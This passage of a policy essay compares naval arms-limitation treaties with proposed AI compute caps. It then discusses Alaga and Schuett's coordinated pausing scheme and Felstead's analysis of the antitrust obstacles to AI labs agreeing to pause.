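Governments mostly got around the limits legally. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 didn't restrict how many cruisers a country could own, so navies built dozens, many of them close to the limit of 10,000 tons per ship. The United States and Japan turned unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, as the treaty allowed. Japan also designed a small carrier, the *Ryūjō*, to stay below the 10,000 tons at which a ship counted as a carrier. In 1930, a further treaty signed in London extended the carrier limits to these smaller ships and limited the American, British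 and Japanese cruiser fleets. By then, navies had been competing to build cruisers for eight years.

Companies under a compute cap would have similar options, such as improving their algorithms or doing many training runs just below a threshold. A regulator would need to revise the rules much faster than the navies did. The Washington Treaty provided for a conference on technical developments after eight years, but the compute needed for a given AI capability may fall by a factor of three or more in a single year.

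The treaty ended because Japan no longer accepted a lower limit than the United States. Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%, along with a promise that the United States and Britain wouldn't build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. In the 1930s it demanded equality, and the others refused. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and two years later the limits lapsed for all five countries.

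A deal between the United States and China could run into the same problem. Capping research at the same percentage in both countries would lock in America's compute advantage, which ChinaTalk estimates at roughly sixteenfold. That is a far worse ratio for China than the one Japan rejected. China might want something in return, as Japan did in 1922, or a limit on single training runs instead.

The naval limits were also easier to accept than a compute cap because cheating posed less risk. A cruiser that was 10% too heavy couldn't decide a war, and forbidden battleships would have taken years to build, giving rivals time to respond. An AI company with enough hidden chips could complete a forbidden training run in weeks.

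### The proposal for coordinated pausing

No group of AI companies has yet accepted a binding common limit. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all of them to pause large training runs for six months, and none did. That September, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a narrower scheme that would begin only when a test found something dangerous:

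1. Developers or auditors test each leading model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and also stop work on similar models.
4. The developer finds out why the model failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold.

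The scheme limits particular models rather than total compute, so developers could use the idle chips for other projects. It would still need some of the same checks as a compute cap, because someone would have to confirm that training had stopped.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing, which differ mainly in who does the checking. They consider the one with a shared auditor especially promising for the near term, and think governments should eventually require pauses by law. Under a contract between developers, a company could pay the penalty and carry on. They also worry that a leading developer might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold its competitors back, much as a company under a compute cap could make false accusations.

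In a survey of 51 experts, 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Having labs scrutinise one another was among the least popular ideas, scoring 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents from the labs rated it higher than academics did, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### When restraint itself breaks the law

Antitrust law could prevent companies from making such an agreement. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, June 2026) examined this question after Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

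Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", whatever the companies' justification. An agreement between competitors to limit output is a standard example, and a joint promise to stop developing and releasing models looks a lot like one.

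The risk depends on the design. Felstead's analysis covers the four versions that Alaga and Schuett propose:

| Version | Who monitors | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Nobody formally, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Low |
| Developers sign a pausing agreement | The developers | High, possibly illegal per se |
| Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor | The auditor | Lower, but still uncertain |
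| The law requires pauses | A regulator | Mostly gone |

Alaga and Schuett hoped that separate contracts with a third party would avoid the problem, though they stress that they aren't antitrust experts. Felstead is more doubtful, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's product.

Felstead also points out that notification, verification and penalties make a pause effective but are evidence of an agreement between the companies. In their research on cartels, Harrington and Skrzypacz advise antitrust authorities to look for competitors that exchange sales reports and compensate one another. Companies under a jointly agreed cap might do both with compute, which could attract antitrust scrutiny.

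Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1978, an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the actual loss.

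A cap on research compute might look less like an output limit than a pause does, because companies could use the freed chips to serve more customers, but it might still be illegal. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. The government objected that the agreement slowed research, which a compute cap is also meant to do.

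The companies or the government could reduce the risk in several ways:

- **Official guidance.** The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could explain when they would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. This would help, but it wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.
- **Government-sponsored agreements.** The Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies when there may be a direct threat to national defence, and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Whether it could cover a limit on AI research is untested.
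- **A specific exemption.** Congress has passed these before, including one in 1918 for associations of American exporters. Felstead wants any protection for AI companies to be narrow, with conditions that stop them from using safety as cover for ordinary collusion.
- **A legal duty.** If a statute required companies to stop, obeying it would not be a conspiracy. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely one in the near term.

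An American exemption wouldn't protect companies from European law, which also prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Companies agreeing to a worldwide cap would need legal protection in each major market, though it would be simpler for governments to impose the limit themselves.

The two American agencies withdrew their old guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into new ones, and several submissions asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. By December they appear to have issued no guidance that covers a pause or a compute cap. The September accord at the White House doesn't test the law, because it doesn't commit the companies to any limit on development. The Sanders bill would avoid the problem by legally requiring companies to stop training.
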